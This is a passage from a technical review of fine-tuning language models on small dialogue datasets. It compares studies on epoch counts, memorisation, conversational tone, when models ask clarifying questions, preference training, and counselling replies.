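Suppose that "What happened?" and "Tell me more" are equally good replies to a vague message, and that the held-out conversations use each half the time. Before the extra epochs, the model gives each a probability of 0.4 and leaves 0.2 for worse replies. The average loss, treating each reply as a single choice, is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. After the extra epochs, the model gives "What happened?" 0.95 and "Tell me more" 0.01. The loss is now

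½(−ln 0.95) + ½(−ln 0.01) = 0.03 + 2.30 = 2.33 nats

The loss has more than doubled, but the chance of a worse reply has fallen from 20% to 4%. The model now assigns most of its probability to one of the two good wordings, so the loss is high whenever the held-out reply uses the other.

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was near zero. They then tested the models on a news text containing the words "press coverage of Manchester City". After "Manchester", the untuned Llama 3.1 8B gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%. The fine-tuned version gave "United" 92.8% and "City" 2.0%, though neither "Manchester" nor "United" appeared in the training passages. Both versions would have written "United", but the loss on "City" rose from 1.56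 to 3.91 nats.

But confidence doesn't fully explain why the text gets better. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, for 260 epochs on 2,000 samples. They then made the untuned model just as confident by lowering its temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities without changing their order. The share of distinct tokens in the untuned model's text stayed at 0.40, while the fine-tuned model reached 0.68. Fine-tuning had also changed which token was most probable in 43% of cases. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, however, full fine-tuning of this kind barely reduced repeated word pairs. The researchers also point out that counting distinct and repeated tokens doesn't measure coherence or accuracy.

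Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that as LIMA trained, its perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples got worse while ChatGPT's grades for its replies improved. They chose their checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth epochs, after only 160 to 320 updates at a batch size of 32. LIMA may have needed several epochs just to get enough updates, and a smaller batch might have achieved the same result in fewer.

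### What memorisation costs

A model can memorise a dataset and still rarely copy from it. When Carlsson and colleagues generated 1,000 texts per model, fewer than 2% shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages. Some copied runs were much longer, up to 40 tokens in the main test. A filter that blocked copying barely changed people's ratings of the texts. Even rare copying could matter with counselling or customer-support data, where training replies may contain private information.

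The fine-tuned models also wrote text that people liked better. Evaluators compared each continuation of a news, encyclopedia or fiction passage with the human original, and the table shows the percentage they found at least as good. "Top choice" means the model always writes its most probable token, and "sampling" means it draws from the most likely tokens.

| Model and length of text | Untuned, top choice | Untuned, sampling | Fine-tuned, top choice |
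|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, 128 tokens | 37.7 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 tokens | 35.0 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B, 256 tokens | 17.1 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 tokens | 25.6 | 38.5 | 42.9 |

The large gains over the untuned models appear when each model always picks its most likely next token, a setting in which an untuned base model tends to fall into loops. Ordinary sampling avoids many of these loops without any training. Compared with sampling from the untuned models, the fine-tuned models had an advantage only on the longer texts, and none at 128 tokens, about the length of a chat reply. A chat model that doesn't already loop would probably gain less.

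In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on maths with LoRA and looked for harm that an ordinary test would miss. The model scored 75.6% on the usual test after 3 epochs and 76.4% after 10, though its perplexity was more than four times as high after 10. The 10-epoch version did worse on six less familiar tests, averaging 58.1% against 60.2% for the 3-epoch version. It also scored lower when the researchers added a harmless opening sentence before the solution (72.4% against 74.1%), and its answers were less varied.

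These losses are small, but they could matter more in conversation, where people rarely phrase things as the training data did. The varied wording that Ruan and colleagues saw disappear may also help make an assistant pleasant to talk to. Carlsson and colleagues instead found more variety between texts after repeating the data, but they started with untuned models that kept repeating themselves.

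Stable accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned the subject. With only 300 training examples from GPQA, Ruan and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 5.4% before training to 21.6% after two epochs and 25.0% after ten, while perplexity rose from 4.8 to 40.5. The final score is no better than guessing, so the extra epochs may have taught the model to choose an option without teaching it any science.

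### Why the 2026 studies recommend different numbers

| | Kopiczko and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base models | 8B models that already followed instructions well |
| Training replies | Reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens | 167 to 3,019 tokens on average |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 or 0.00003 | About 0.001 for LoRA, 0.00003 for full fine-tuning |
| Updates | Up to 51,200 | 5,000 or fewer in eight epochs on 5,000 examples |
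| Measure | Correct answers | Validation loss and a judge's score |
| Best number of epochs | 8 to 64 at 51,200 updates, depending on the model | About 2 by loss, with no clear limit by judged score |

The choice of measure best explains why the two studies stopped training at different points. Kopiczko and colleagues would also have stopped early if they had gone by validation loss, and O'Neill and colleagues would have had no reason to stop at two epochs if they had looked only at the judged score.

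The starting model probably matters as well, because a base model has more to learn about how to answer. *How2Everything* (2026) fine-tuned base and chat versions of the same models on step-by-step instructions. The base Olmo 3 7B's score rose from 24.9 to 26.1, while the chat version's fell from 30.2 to 22.1. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that training rewards one reference wording, while the test accepts any valid procedure. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), chat models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters improved steadily over ten epochs of reasoning data but never caught up with the untuned models. A rising score from one epoch to the next can therefore mean that a model is only recovering from damage that fine-tuning did at the start.

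Learning rate affects how quickly a model memorises repeated data and overfits. In Ruan and colleagues' LoRA runs, a rate of 0.000002 left the training data only partly memorised after ten epochs. At 0.00002, test perplexity was still fairly low after ten epochs but had climbed to 16 after twenty. At 0.0002, it rose much sooner. O'Neill and colleagues used a LoRA rate five times that, so their early overfitting is unsurprising. But their loss also turned upwards at about two epochs with full fine-tuning, at a rate close to the one Kopiczko and colleagues used, so learning rate can't account for the whole difference between the studies.

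Two epochs isn't a general limit, even when judged by loss. *mSFT* (2026) used 1,800 training examples from each of several datasets and found no overfitting on some of them after ten epochs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) puts the limit at 64 repetitions, though its models had only 512 to 992 steps of pre-training and so had far more left to learn than a modern chat model.

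### Evidence closer to dialogue

Neither of the two 2026 studies tested open-ended dialogue. Kopiczko and colleagues included some conversational prompts in their training data but tested only on problems with a right answer. O'Neill and colleagues had their models write only the last assistant turn of each test example, so the models never had to continue from their own earlier replies.

Work on dialogue tends to fix the number of epochs in advance. *ReSURE* (2025) used three for multi-turn conversations. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of short replies in counselling, used one epoch for 5,592 KokoroChat dialogues and two for another 1,898 dialogues. *EvoLM* (2025) tried 1 to 32 epochs and also endorsed the conventional choice of three, but with a 1-billion-parameter base model and 100,000 examples. None of these epoch counts comes from a test of how repetition affects fine-tuning on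 a few thousand conversations.

LIMA's graded replies are the nearest evidence on open-ended answers, but they were single replies. For decisions that depend on earlier steps, the nearest evidence comes from ALFWorld, a text game in which the model reads a description, chooses an action and reads the result. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B for 50 epochs to carry out household tasks in this game. Validation loss was usually lowest within the first few epochs, but task success could keep improving long after that, even on harder tasks than those in training. Some late checkpoints, however, were suddenly much worse. Choosing an action based on the history resembles choosing whether to ask or advise in a dialogue, but in the game it is clear whether the choices worked.

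For a chat model and 3,000 conversations, runs of one, two, four and eight epochs would cover the range in which the studies disagree. They should be separate runs, because the learning rate is still high two epochs into an eight-epoch run. O'Neill and colleagues trained one model for eight epochs without lowering the rate. It ended with almost the same validation loss as the normal run, but its task score was lower.

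The developer should then compare the models on new conversations, because a model can do well on the training conversations by memorising them. If the training reply to "My sister has stopped talking to me" asks what happened, a model will reproduce it after enough passes, whether it has learned to ask for missing information or has only memorised that reply. High accuracy on the training replies shows that the model is no longer underfitted. If it still makes the wrong choice with a new user, more passes over the same 3,000 conversations are unlikely to help.

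## Tone, multi-turn coherence and asking for clarification

After enough passes over 3,000 conversations, a model may reproduce their surface style (tone, length, format and stock phrases) perfectly and still give advice when it should have asked a question. A reader can see surface style in a single reply, whereas conversational judgement means choosing whether to ask, answer, listen or disagree at a given turn, based on the whole conversation. Studies of small datasets suggest that models usually learn surface style sooner, but how much sooner depends on the task and on what the researchers measured.

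### A conversational tone from 100 examples

In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) wanted a voice assistant whose answers sound natural when read aloud. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write 10,000 questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, then rephrase each answer in simpler, chattier language. Each example was one question with one answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model, with LoRA, and two OpenAI models through OpenAI's service. They trained on 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 9,000 examples for five epochs and tested on 1,000 held-out examples.

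They measured tone with the Flesch reading-ease score:

F = 206.835 − 1.015 · (words / sentences) − 84.6 · (syllables / words)

Short sentences and short words give a high score. Marquardt and Brule kept a training answer only if it scored at least 75, and counted a model's reply as conversational if it scored at least 60. The table shows the percentage of conversational replies.

| Model | Untuned, with detailed prompt | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 9,000 examples |
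|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4 | 90.8 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6 | 90.1 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, good settings | 23.1 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 97.6 |

Most of the gain came from the first 100 examples, just as format errors in maths answers largely disappeared after 100. The prompt for the untuned models specified a natural spoken tone, one to four sentences and a Flesch score above 60. It contained no example replies, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

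The result at 100 examples also depends heavily on the training settings. These results are for Llama 3.2 1B with a rank-64 adapter, where "8-bit" and "16-bit" give the precision of the frozen weights.

| Frozen weights | Learning rate | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.001 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 97.6 |
| 8-bit | 0.0001 | 32.0 | 93.2 | 96.7 |
| 16-bit | 0.001 | 51.1 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
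| 16-bit | 0.0001 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 50.8 |

With 100 examples and a batch size of 32, five epochs give only about 20 updates. The bottom row looks like underfitting. After 9,000 examples and about 1,400 updates, half the replies still missed the target, but with a higher learning rate on the same data, 97% met it. Marquardt and Brule suggest that 8-bit storage helped by adding noise that prevents overfitting, though they call this idea speculative. Their explanation fits these results poorly, because the 16-bit runs improved with a higher learning rate and more updates, as underfitted models do.

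The Flesch score is also a narrow measure. Suppose again that a user writes only, "My sister has stopped talking to me." The reply "What happened? Tell me more" scores 103, and "Write to her. Say sorry first" scores 105. Both pass easily, although the second recommends an apology when the user hasn't said what the quarrel was about. Marquardt and Brule checked content by comparing the meaning of each reply with that of the reference answer, using numerical representations of the two texts. The similarity rose after fine-tuning, so the replies stayed on topic, but this comparison could easily miss a wrong date. Every test was a single question, so the results don't show whether the tone would last through a long conversation.

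### Thirty dialogues added to LIMA

Before Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training data, LIMA could refer back to previous turns, but in six of ten live conversations it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. They wrote ten of the dialogues themselves, adapted the other 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and retrained the base model on all 1,030 examples. They then held ten more conversations from the same prompts.

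| | 1,000 single-turn examples | With 30 dialogues added |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent replies | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Failed replies | 15 of 42 | 1 of 46 |

The new version was judged significantly better than the old one in seven conversations and equal to it in three. If the two versions were equally good, the chance that the same one would win all seven conversations that weren't ties would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%. The dialogues therefore probably helped.

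How much they helped is far less certain. One misunderstanding can spoil several replies in a row, so the effective sample size is closer to the ten conversations than to the 46 replies. One failed conversation in ten gives a 95% interval for the true failure rate of under 1% to about 45%. The researchers' expectations may also have influenced their ratings.

Even the published excerpts contain a lapse, in which the retrained model wrote a story about a time traveller in ancient Egypt but gave it a title about visiting aliens. When the user objected that the story had no aliens, the model agreed but kept defending the title.

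This result is now mainly of historical interest. LIMA started from a base model, and the 30 dialogues were its only multi-turn examples. A current chat model has already seen many such conversations, so 30 more would be unlikely to produce a similar jump. Nevertheless, *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten off-the-shelf models on conversations that called for clarification and found that they often answered too early and did substantially worse as the dialogue went on.

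### Three tests of when to ask

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, measured the choice between asking and answering separately from the quality of the final answer. They fine-tuned Zephyr 7B, a chat model, on 50, 100 or 250 conversations from each of three tasks:

- In PACIFIC, a user asks about a company's accounts, for example its total liabilities, and may forget to name the year.
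- In Abg-CoQA, the questions concern a written passage, and some could refer to more than one thing in it.
- In AmbigSQL, the user wants information from a database, and the model has to write the query in SQL, a database language.

If the model asked a question, Gemini played the user and replied, so that the conversation could continue to an answer.

The researchers built AmbigSQL by taking clear requests from an existing collection and having Gemini remove a detail from each, such as which group of people the user meant. The test set includes both the original and the altered requests, so only half need a clarifying question, and both halves have the same target queries. The table shows the results of plain supervised fine-tuning, in per cent.

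| Training conversations | Right choice to ask or answer | Correct query, all requests | Correct query after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77.4 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 43.3 | 34.3 |
| 250 | 99.8 | 51.0 | 50.7 |
| 14,000 | 99.8 | 63.1 | 60.4 |

After fine-tuning on 100 conversations, the model nearly always chose correctly whether to ask a question, but only a third of the exchanges in which it asked one ended in a correct query. To end with a correct query, the model also has to ask about the missing detail, use the user's reply, and write SQL that works.

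Because of the last requirement, the gap may measure skill at writing SQL. A comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro gives this some support. With ten example conversations in its prompt, that model made the right choice only 72.1% of the time, yet 75.2% of the queries it wrote after asking for clarification were correct.

The column for all requests helps separate the two skills. From 100 conversations on, the model makes almost no wrong choices, so the overall rate S should be close to the average of the rate on clear requests, C, and the rate after asking, Q:

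S ≈ (C + Q) / 2, so C ≈ 2S − Q

By this estimate, the model wrote correct queries for about 52% of clear requests after training on 100 conversations, 51% after 250 and 66% after 14,000. After 100 conversations, it wrote correct queries for only 34% of the requests it had asked about. The target queries are the same, so SQL skill can't explain this 18-point gap. The gap had almost disappeared by 250 conversations, and the later improvement also appeared on clear requests, so it probably came from better SQL. The model seems to have learned whether to ask within about 100 conversations and how to use the reply within about 250, while its SQL kept improving for much longer. These are rough estimates for one model on one task.

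The near-perfect choices may also overstate what the model learned. Gemini generated all the ambiguous requests, while the clear ones came from a collection labelled by people. A model could do well by recognising the wording of a rewritten request, without checking whether anything was missing.

On the reading-comprehension task, the results of plain fine-tuning rose and then fell as the number of conversations increased. The model chose correctly 55.3% of the time after 50 conversations, 70.7% after 100 and 56.3% after 250. The similarity of its final answers to the reference answers also rose from 64.2 to 69.4, then fell to 59.8.

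Most questions in this test are clear, about 88% of them judging by other scores in the study. If that estimate is right, missed ambiguities account for at most 12 points of the 43.7% error rate at 250 conversations. The remaining errors are unnecessary requests for clarification, which the model made on more than a third of the clear questions.

It isn't clear why the larger dataset did worse. Chen and colleagues warn that crowd workers' labels can be noisy, and that a model trained on them may learn to ask unnecessary questions. The result could also be due to chance, since small samples can differ in how many ambiguous questions they contain. Either way, training on another 150 conversations didn't reliably teach the model when to ask for clarification.

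### Why imitation gives a weak signal

The choice of action has little effect on the loss, as the earlier example of a 150-token reply showed. A choice between two actions carries at most one bit of information, so the 12,000 choices in the example dataset make up less than half a per cent of the 2.6 million bits in its replies.

Dialogues used for fine-tuning contain far more evidence about tone than about when to ask for clarification. A house tone shows in almost every sentence, so even 100 replies contain thousands of words that illustrate it. The tone also stays much the same whatever the user has said, whereas the right moment to ask a question depends on the conversation.

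Imitation data also contains no examples of wrong replies. Fine-tuning makes "What happened?" more probable, and other openings become less probable only because the probabilities must add up to 1. The data doesn't label the five tips for mending family relations as a mistake. Because the earlier turns in training are always correct, the model is never trained to recover after asking a bad question.

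Imitation can still be useful. The SQL model learned a consistent choice from 100 conversations, possibly because the ambiguous requests were easy to recognise. Imitation is likely to work less well when the cues are subtle or few examples show the difference between cases.

### Training on preferred and rejected replies

A developer can add the missing evidence by giving the model two replies to the same conversation history, one preferred and one rejected. The method that Chen and colleagues built on, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this loss:

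L = −log σ( β log[π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)] )

The preferred reply is y₊ and the rejected one is y₋. The model being trained gives a reply probability π, and a frozen copy from the start of training gives it probability π₀. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

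Suppose the preferred reply is "That sounds hard. What happened?" and the rejected one is "That sounds hard. Write to her." The first sentence has the same probability in both replies, so it cancels out of the formula, and making this expression of sympathy more likely doesn't lower the loss. Suppose training also raises the probability of "What" from 0.2 to 0.7, lowers that of "Write" from 0.7 to 0.2, and leaves the other tokens unchanged. With β = 0.1, the loss falls 17%, from 0.693 to 0.576. In ordinary fine-tuning on a 150-token reply with an average loss of 1 nat, the same rise for "What" lowers the loss by only 0.8%.

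The two percentages show how much more of the loss comes from the decision, but they don't directly measure learning speed, because optimisers such as Adam rescale the updates. Real pairs share less wording than this one, so style cancels only partly.

Chen and colleagues call their version action-based contrastive self-training. It works like this:

1. Every assistant turn in the data has a label, "clarify" or "answer". Gemini writes a reply that does the opposite, and this becomes the first rejected reply.
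2. During training, the model writes its own reply to the same history.
3. If that reply makes the wrong choice, it takes the place of the rejected reply.
4. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the preferred reply if the answer is good enough, and the rejected one if it isn't.
5. The software updates the model with the DPO loss.

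The model therefore learns from mistakes it is currently likely to make. The table compares this method with plain fine-tuning on the same numbers of conversations.

| Task and measure | Plain, 50 | Contrastive, 50 | Plain, 250 | Contrastive, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: right choice | 77.4 | 80.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| SQL: correct query after asking | 13.9 | 38.1 | 50.7 | 53.0 |
| Finance: right choice | 86.7 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
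| Finance: answer score after asking | 43.5 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 62.0 |
| Reading: right choice | 55.3 | 84.7 | 56.3 | 86.2 |
| Reading: similarity of final answer | 64.2 | 68.8 | 59.8 | 75.1 |

In the SQL and finance tasks, contrastive training helped most when the model was trained on only 50 conversations, and it most improved how the model continued after asking a clarifying question. In the finance task, the contrastive model trained on 50 conversations handled users' replies about as well as the plain model trained on 250.

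The large gain in reading comprehension is less impressive than it looks, because a model that never asked for clarification would make the right choice about 88% of the time, slightly more often than the contrastive model. Macro F1 is a fairer measure because it gives the rare ambiguous questions as much weight as the common clear ones. On this measure, the contrastive model scored 52.3 with 50 conversations and 53.3 with 250, while plain fine-tuning scored 52.6 with 100. The contrastive method seems mostly to have stopped the model from asking needless questions, but it did little to help the model recognise ambiguity.

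The researchers also removed parts of the method, using 50 conversations from the finance task.

| Training method | Choice to ask or answer (macro F1) | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| Contrastive, with actions chosen at random | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| Contrastive, with fixed pairs only | 74.8 | 40.5 |
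| Fixed pairs plus the model's own replies | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full method, with simulated continuations | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Preference training did worse than plain fine-tuning when the pairs didn't contrast the right action with the wrong one. Fixed pairs improved the model's choice of action but not the answers that followed. Adding the model's own replies improved both, and continuing the conversation mainly improved the answers.

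During training, the full method also checks each final answer against the correct one. Plain fine-tuning doesn't receive this information, so the full method's advantage doesn't come from contrast alone. The check is easy when the answer is a sum of money or a database query, but much harder in a conversation about grief, where nobody can look up the right outcome.

### Questions that only look ambiguous

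Plain fine-tuning can teach a model to judge well when to ask for clarification if the data cover the difficult cases. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, fine-tuned small IBM models with LoRA on 3,509 examples. Each example pairs a conversation history, and sometimes retrieved documents, with either the word "CLEAR" or a clarifying question as the output.

The training set has 967 ambiguous requests and 1,800 plainly clear ones. The other 742 are hard negatives, which look ambiguous but aren't. For example, a user asks when "this division" is open after saying she works in the Northeast division. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on 383 test examples.

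| Model | Ambiguous | Plainly clear | Hard negatives | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, fine-tuned | 91.3 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro, fine-tuned | 84.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro, fine-tuned without hard negatives | 97.1 | 97.5 | 35.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 73.1 |

Without the hard negatives, the small model asked a clarifying question in nearly two-thirds of the cases that only looked ambiguous. This is an example of the insufficient coverage described earlier, because the remaining data fit both "ask when something is missing" and "ask when the wording is vague", and the model's behaviour was closer to the second rule. Removing the hard negatives also shrank the dataset by a fifth, but this is unlikely to be the cause, because the score on plainly clear requests barely changed.

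The output format probably also helped. For the 2,542 clear examples, the whole output is one word in a fixed wrapper, so the decision is a large part of what the model has to predict. *PACT* (2026), a study of robot assistants, takes this further by training a separate adapter to produce only "Ask" or "NoAsk" and computing the loss on only those tokens. A developer could do the same for dialogue by training one adapter to decide what to do and another to write the reply, though this would add a step at every turn.

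The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol needs some care because it received only written rules, while the small models could also learn from training examples how the researchers had applied those rules. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 test examples and disagreed on four, all among the sample's 20 hard negatives. They therefore agreed on 80% of the hard negatives, whereas the best fine-tuned model matched the official labels on 96.2%. Part of that model's score probably comes from learning this dataset's labelling conventions.

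The skill carried over to new subjects. Granite 4.0 Micro chose correctly in 92.6% of banking examples and 90.2% of telecoms examples, close to its 92.4% on familiar subjects, although He and colleagues built those tests in much the same way as the training set. All the ambiguity is also of one type, in which the user could mean any of several cards, parks or languages. The dataset doesn't cover other problems, such as deciding whether an upset user wants advice or a listener.

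### Asking and then using the answer

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, also studied the PACIFIC finance task, using two other chat models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained all the weights for eight epochs. GPT-4o simulated the user and graded the answers.

| | Llama 3 8B, untuned | Llama 3 8B, tuned | Qwen2.5 7B, untuned | Qwen2.5 7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked when the request was ambiguous | 0.3% | 68.1% | 5.3% | 71.3% |
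| Answered when the request was clear | 99.9% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| Correct when it answered a clear request | 31.9% | 38.0% | 23.5% | 35.7% |
| Correct after asking about an ambiguous request | 0% | 28.4% | 0% | 18.0% |

Fine-tuning changed whether the models asked for clarification far more than it changed their answers. Su and Healey conclude that the main bottleneck is answering after clarification. However, the tuned models also failed on more than 60% of clear requests, so much of the shortfall must come from the difficulty of the financial questions. Compared with clear requests, the extra loss after asking is about 10 points for Llama and 18 for Qwen.

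Some of that extra loss comes from models asking the wrong question. If a model's question didn't match the expected one, the simulated user replied only "irrelevant", and the model didn't get the missing detail. A real user would often have offered something useful.

Extra examples of asking for clarification did little to close the gap. When Su and Healey had GPT-4o add one turn to each training dialogue, Llama's overall rate of correct answers rose from 34% to 38%. Adding nine turns raised it only to 40%. With three added turns, they varied the share that called for clarification from 10% to 90%, and the overall rate stayed between 38% and 41%. When they added a one-sentence reason for each choice to the training data, the rate fell to 25%.

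### Rewarding what a question leads to

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the later effects of their replies. It had a model propose several replies at each turn and simulated the next few turns of conversation after each one. A reply scored well if the simulated conversation brought the user closer to the goal, stayed short and seemed engaging to a judge. This produced 500 training conversations of about five turns for each of three tasks. *CollabLLM* then used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, either on the best replies alone or on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In a further stage, called online DPO, the model generated new replies during training.

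| Version | Document similarity | Working code | Correct maths | Interactivity in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Fine-tuned on the best replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

Document similarity compares the finished text with the article the simulated user had in mind, and interactivity is a judge's rating out of 100. Preference training raised the interactivity rating far more than the success rates. On the 200 maths problems, the best version solved 33 and the version trained on the best replies solved 27, a difference that could be due to chance.

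Plain fine-tuning might also have closed some of the gap with better-chosen hyperparameters. It used a LoRA learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the best rate in the customer tasks described earlier, and its three epochs gave at most about 125 updates. The first preference stage had an even lower rate but ran for eight epochs.

In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the fully trained model than with the untuned one, and people spent 10.4% less time. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given, so an assistant that readily asks questions can still lose track of the conversation.

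Wu and colleagues also used the reading-comprehension questions from Abg-CoQA to test the version trained on programming conversations. After training, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, but also on 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%. The tendency to ask transferred to the new task more fully than the ability to tell when asking was necessary.

In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a case where imitation made results worse. They took written-out reasoning, found the steps where the model was least certain, and inserted a question to the user and a simulated reply at those points. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the result, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and training favours the more successful ones. An attempt earned a reward only if the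 final answer was right, with a bonus for asking few, helpful questions.

| Stage | Maths problems solved | Programming tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned reasoning model | 15.2% | 9.1% |
| After imitating questions | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| After reinforcement learning with a simulated user | 32.7% | 22.9% |

The first stage taught the model to pause and ask questions, but a judge rated those it asked about maths problems as not very helpful. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled that rating. It also gave the model practice on the kinds of task in the test, which the imitation data didn't. In a control run where the model had to supply the user's side itself, reinforcement learning raised the maths score only to 20.8%, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement.

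Other recent projects start with imitation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 1,580 multi-turn examples of tool use, followed by reinforcement learning with a simulated user. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) summarises a method that scores each possible clarifying question by the accuracy of the answer it leads to, then trains on preferred and rejected questions. The paper also notes that clarifying questions remain scarce in practice.

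These results show that newer small models also learn to ask more easily than they learn when to ask or how to use the reply. None of the studies that trained models to ask used a leading model from 2026. Prompted models of different generations also make opposite errors. In the tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o missed more than half the ambiguous requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught 93.3% of them but also asked about more than a quarter of the plainly clear ones. A developer who starts from a newer chat model may therefore need training examples that show when to answer directly.

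The developer can find out which examples are missing by running the fine-tuned model on conversations held back from training and marking each reply as the right or wrong choice. The wrong replies can then be used as rejected replies, paired with the replies from the dataset. Conversations used for these pairs can no longer serve as a test, so the developer needs a separate set that is never used for training.

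## Empathy and counselling skills

A clarifying question is usually a request for a missing fact, such as the year of a financial report. In counselling, a person may have given all the facts and still need to talk. The counsellor then has to explore the person's feelings, hold back judgement and advice, and choose when to ask a question, sometimes after waiting several turns.

In an invented exchange, a woman writes that she hasn't opened her mother's letters since the funeral. A kindly worded reply might be, "I'm so sorry. Your feelings are valid. Could a friend read them with you?" This offers a remedy before she has said what the trouble is. A counsellor might say only, "You haven't opened them." The woman then adds that she picks one up every evening and puts it back. The counsellor asks what she thinks about while holding it, and she answers that her mother may have died angry with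 her. The counsellor could ask that question only after her second message.

### Brief replies in counselling data

A minimal response is a brief reply that shows attention and leaves the other person free to go on, such as "You haven't opened them". *When Less Is More* measures how often such replies occur in seven counselling datasets, and counts both "I see" and short reflections such as "that sounds difficult" as minimal responses.

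| Dataset | Origin | Counsellor replies | Minimal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | Language model | 491,304 | 3 |
| SmileChat | Language model | 309,698 | 69 |
| PsyDTCorpus | Language model | 86,054 | 1 |
| CPsyCounD | Language model | 24,220 | 1 |
| KokoroChat | Role-play by counsellors | 237,735 | 11,302 (4.8%) |
| PsyDial-D4 | Real online sessions, partly rewritten | 90,031 | 3,639 (4.0%) |
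| AnnoMI | Transcribed videos | 4,859 | 1,005 (20.7%) |

In PsyDTCorpus, 67.4% of the counsellor's replies end with a question mark. A model trained on it has many examples of offering sympathy and then asking a question, but only one of letting the client continue.

The study then gave models conversation histories in which a human counsellor had used a minimal response. Two Chinese models trained on synthetic counselling produced one in 0% and 0.35% of cases. A model trained on PsyDial did so in 12.7%, and one trained on KokoroChat, tested in Japanese, in 82.7%. The models differ in more than their data, but the results are consistent with what each could have learned from it. The test doesn't measure whether models avoid minimal responses where they don't fit. Every history called for a brief reply, so a model that always answered "I see" would have scored 100%.

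GPT-5.4 could give minimal responses but never did so under an ordinary prompt in the Chinese or Japanese tests. When the prompt told it to prefer a minimal response while the client was still talking, it gave one in 97% of the Chinese cases and 82% of the Japanese ones.

### Small models and post-traumatic stress

*The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models small enough to run on a personal device could respond well to people with post-traumatic stress. Its synthetic dataset, TIDE, has 10,000 examples covering 500 client profiles with 20 situations each. Each example has one client message and one reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, wrote the replies, which were meant to recognise the emotion, treat the distress as normal and offer support. A clinical psychologist on the team reviewed the material.

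Eight models, with 0.5 to just under 4 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on 6,000 of the examples for three epochs. For each of six client messages, 116 people in the United States rated the empathy of one reply from each model before fine-tuning and one after. The untuned model had the higher average rating in 26 of the resulting 48 comparisons, and the fine-tuned model in 22.

| Subject of the client's message | Untuned ahead | Fine-tuned ahead |
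|---|---|---|
| Panic attack in a shop | 5 | 3 |
| Anger at a woman for leaving | 4 | 4 |
| Depression | 3 | 5 |
| Reliving abuse | 7 | 1 |
| Roommates' noisy party | 3 | 5 |
| Drinking to feel numb | 4 | 4 |

If fine-tuning made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about two-thirds of the time. The untuned models' lead also depends on the message about abuse, without which the fine-tuned models would be ahead by 21 to 19. Each version of a model gave only one reply per message, so the 116 raters' judgements measure how much people liked that reply but are much weaker evidence of how the model usually responds.

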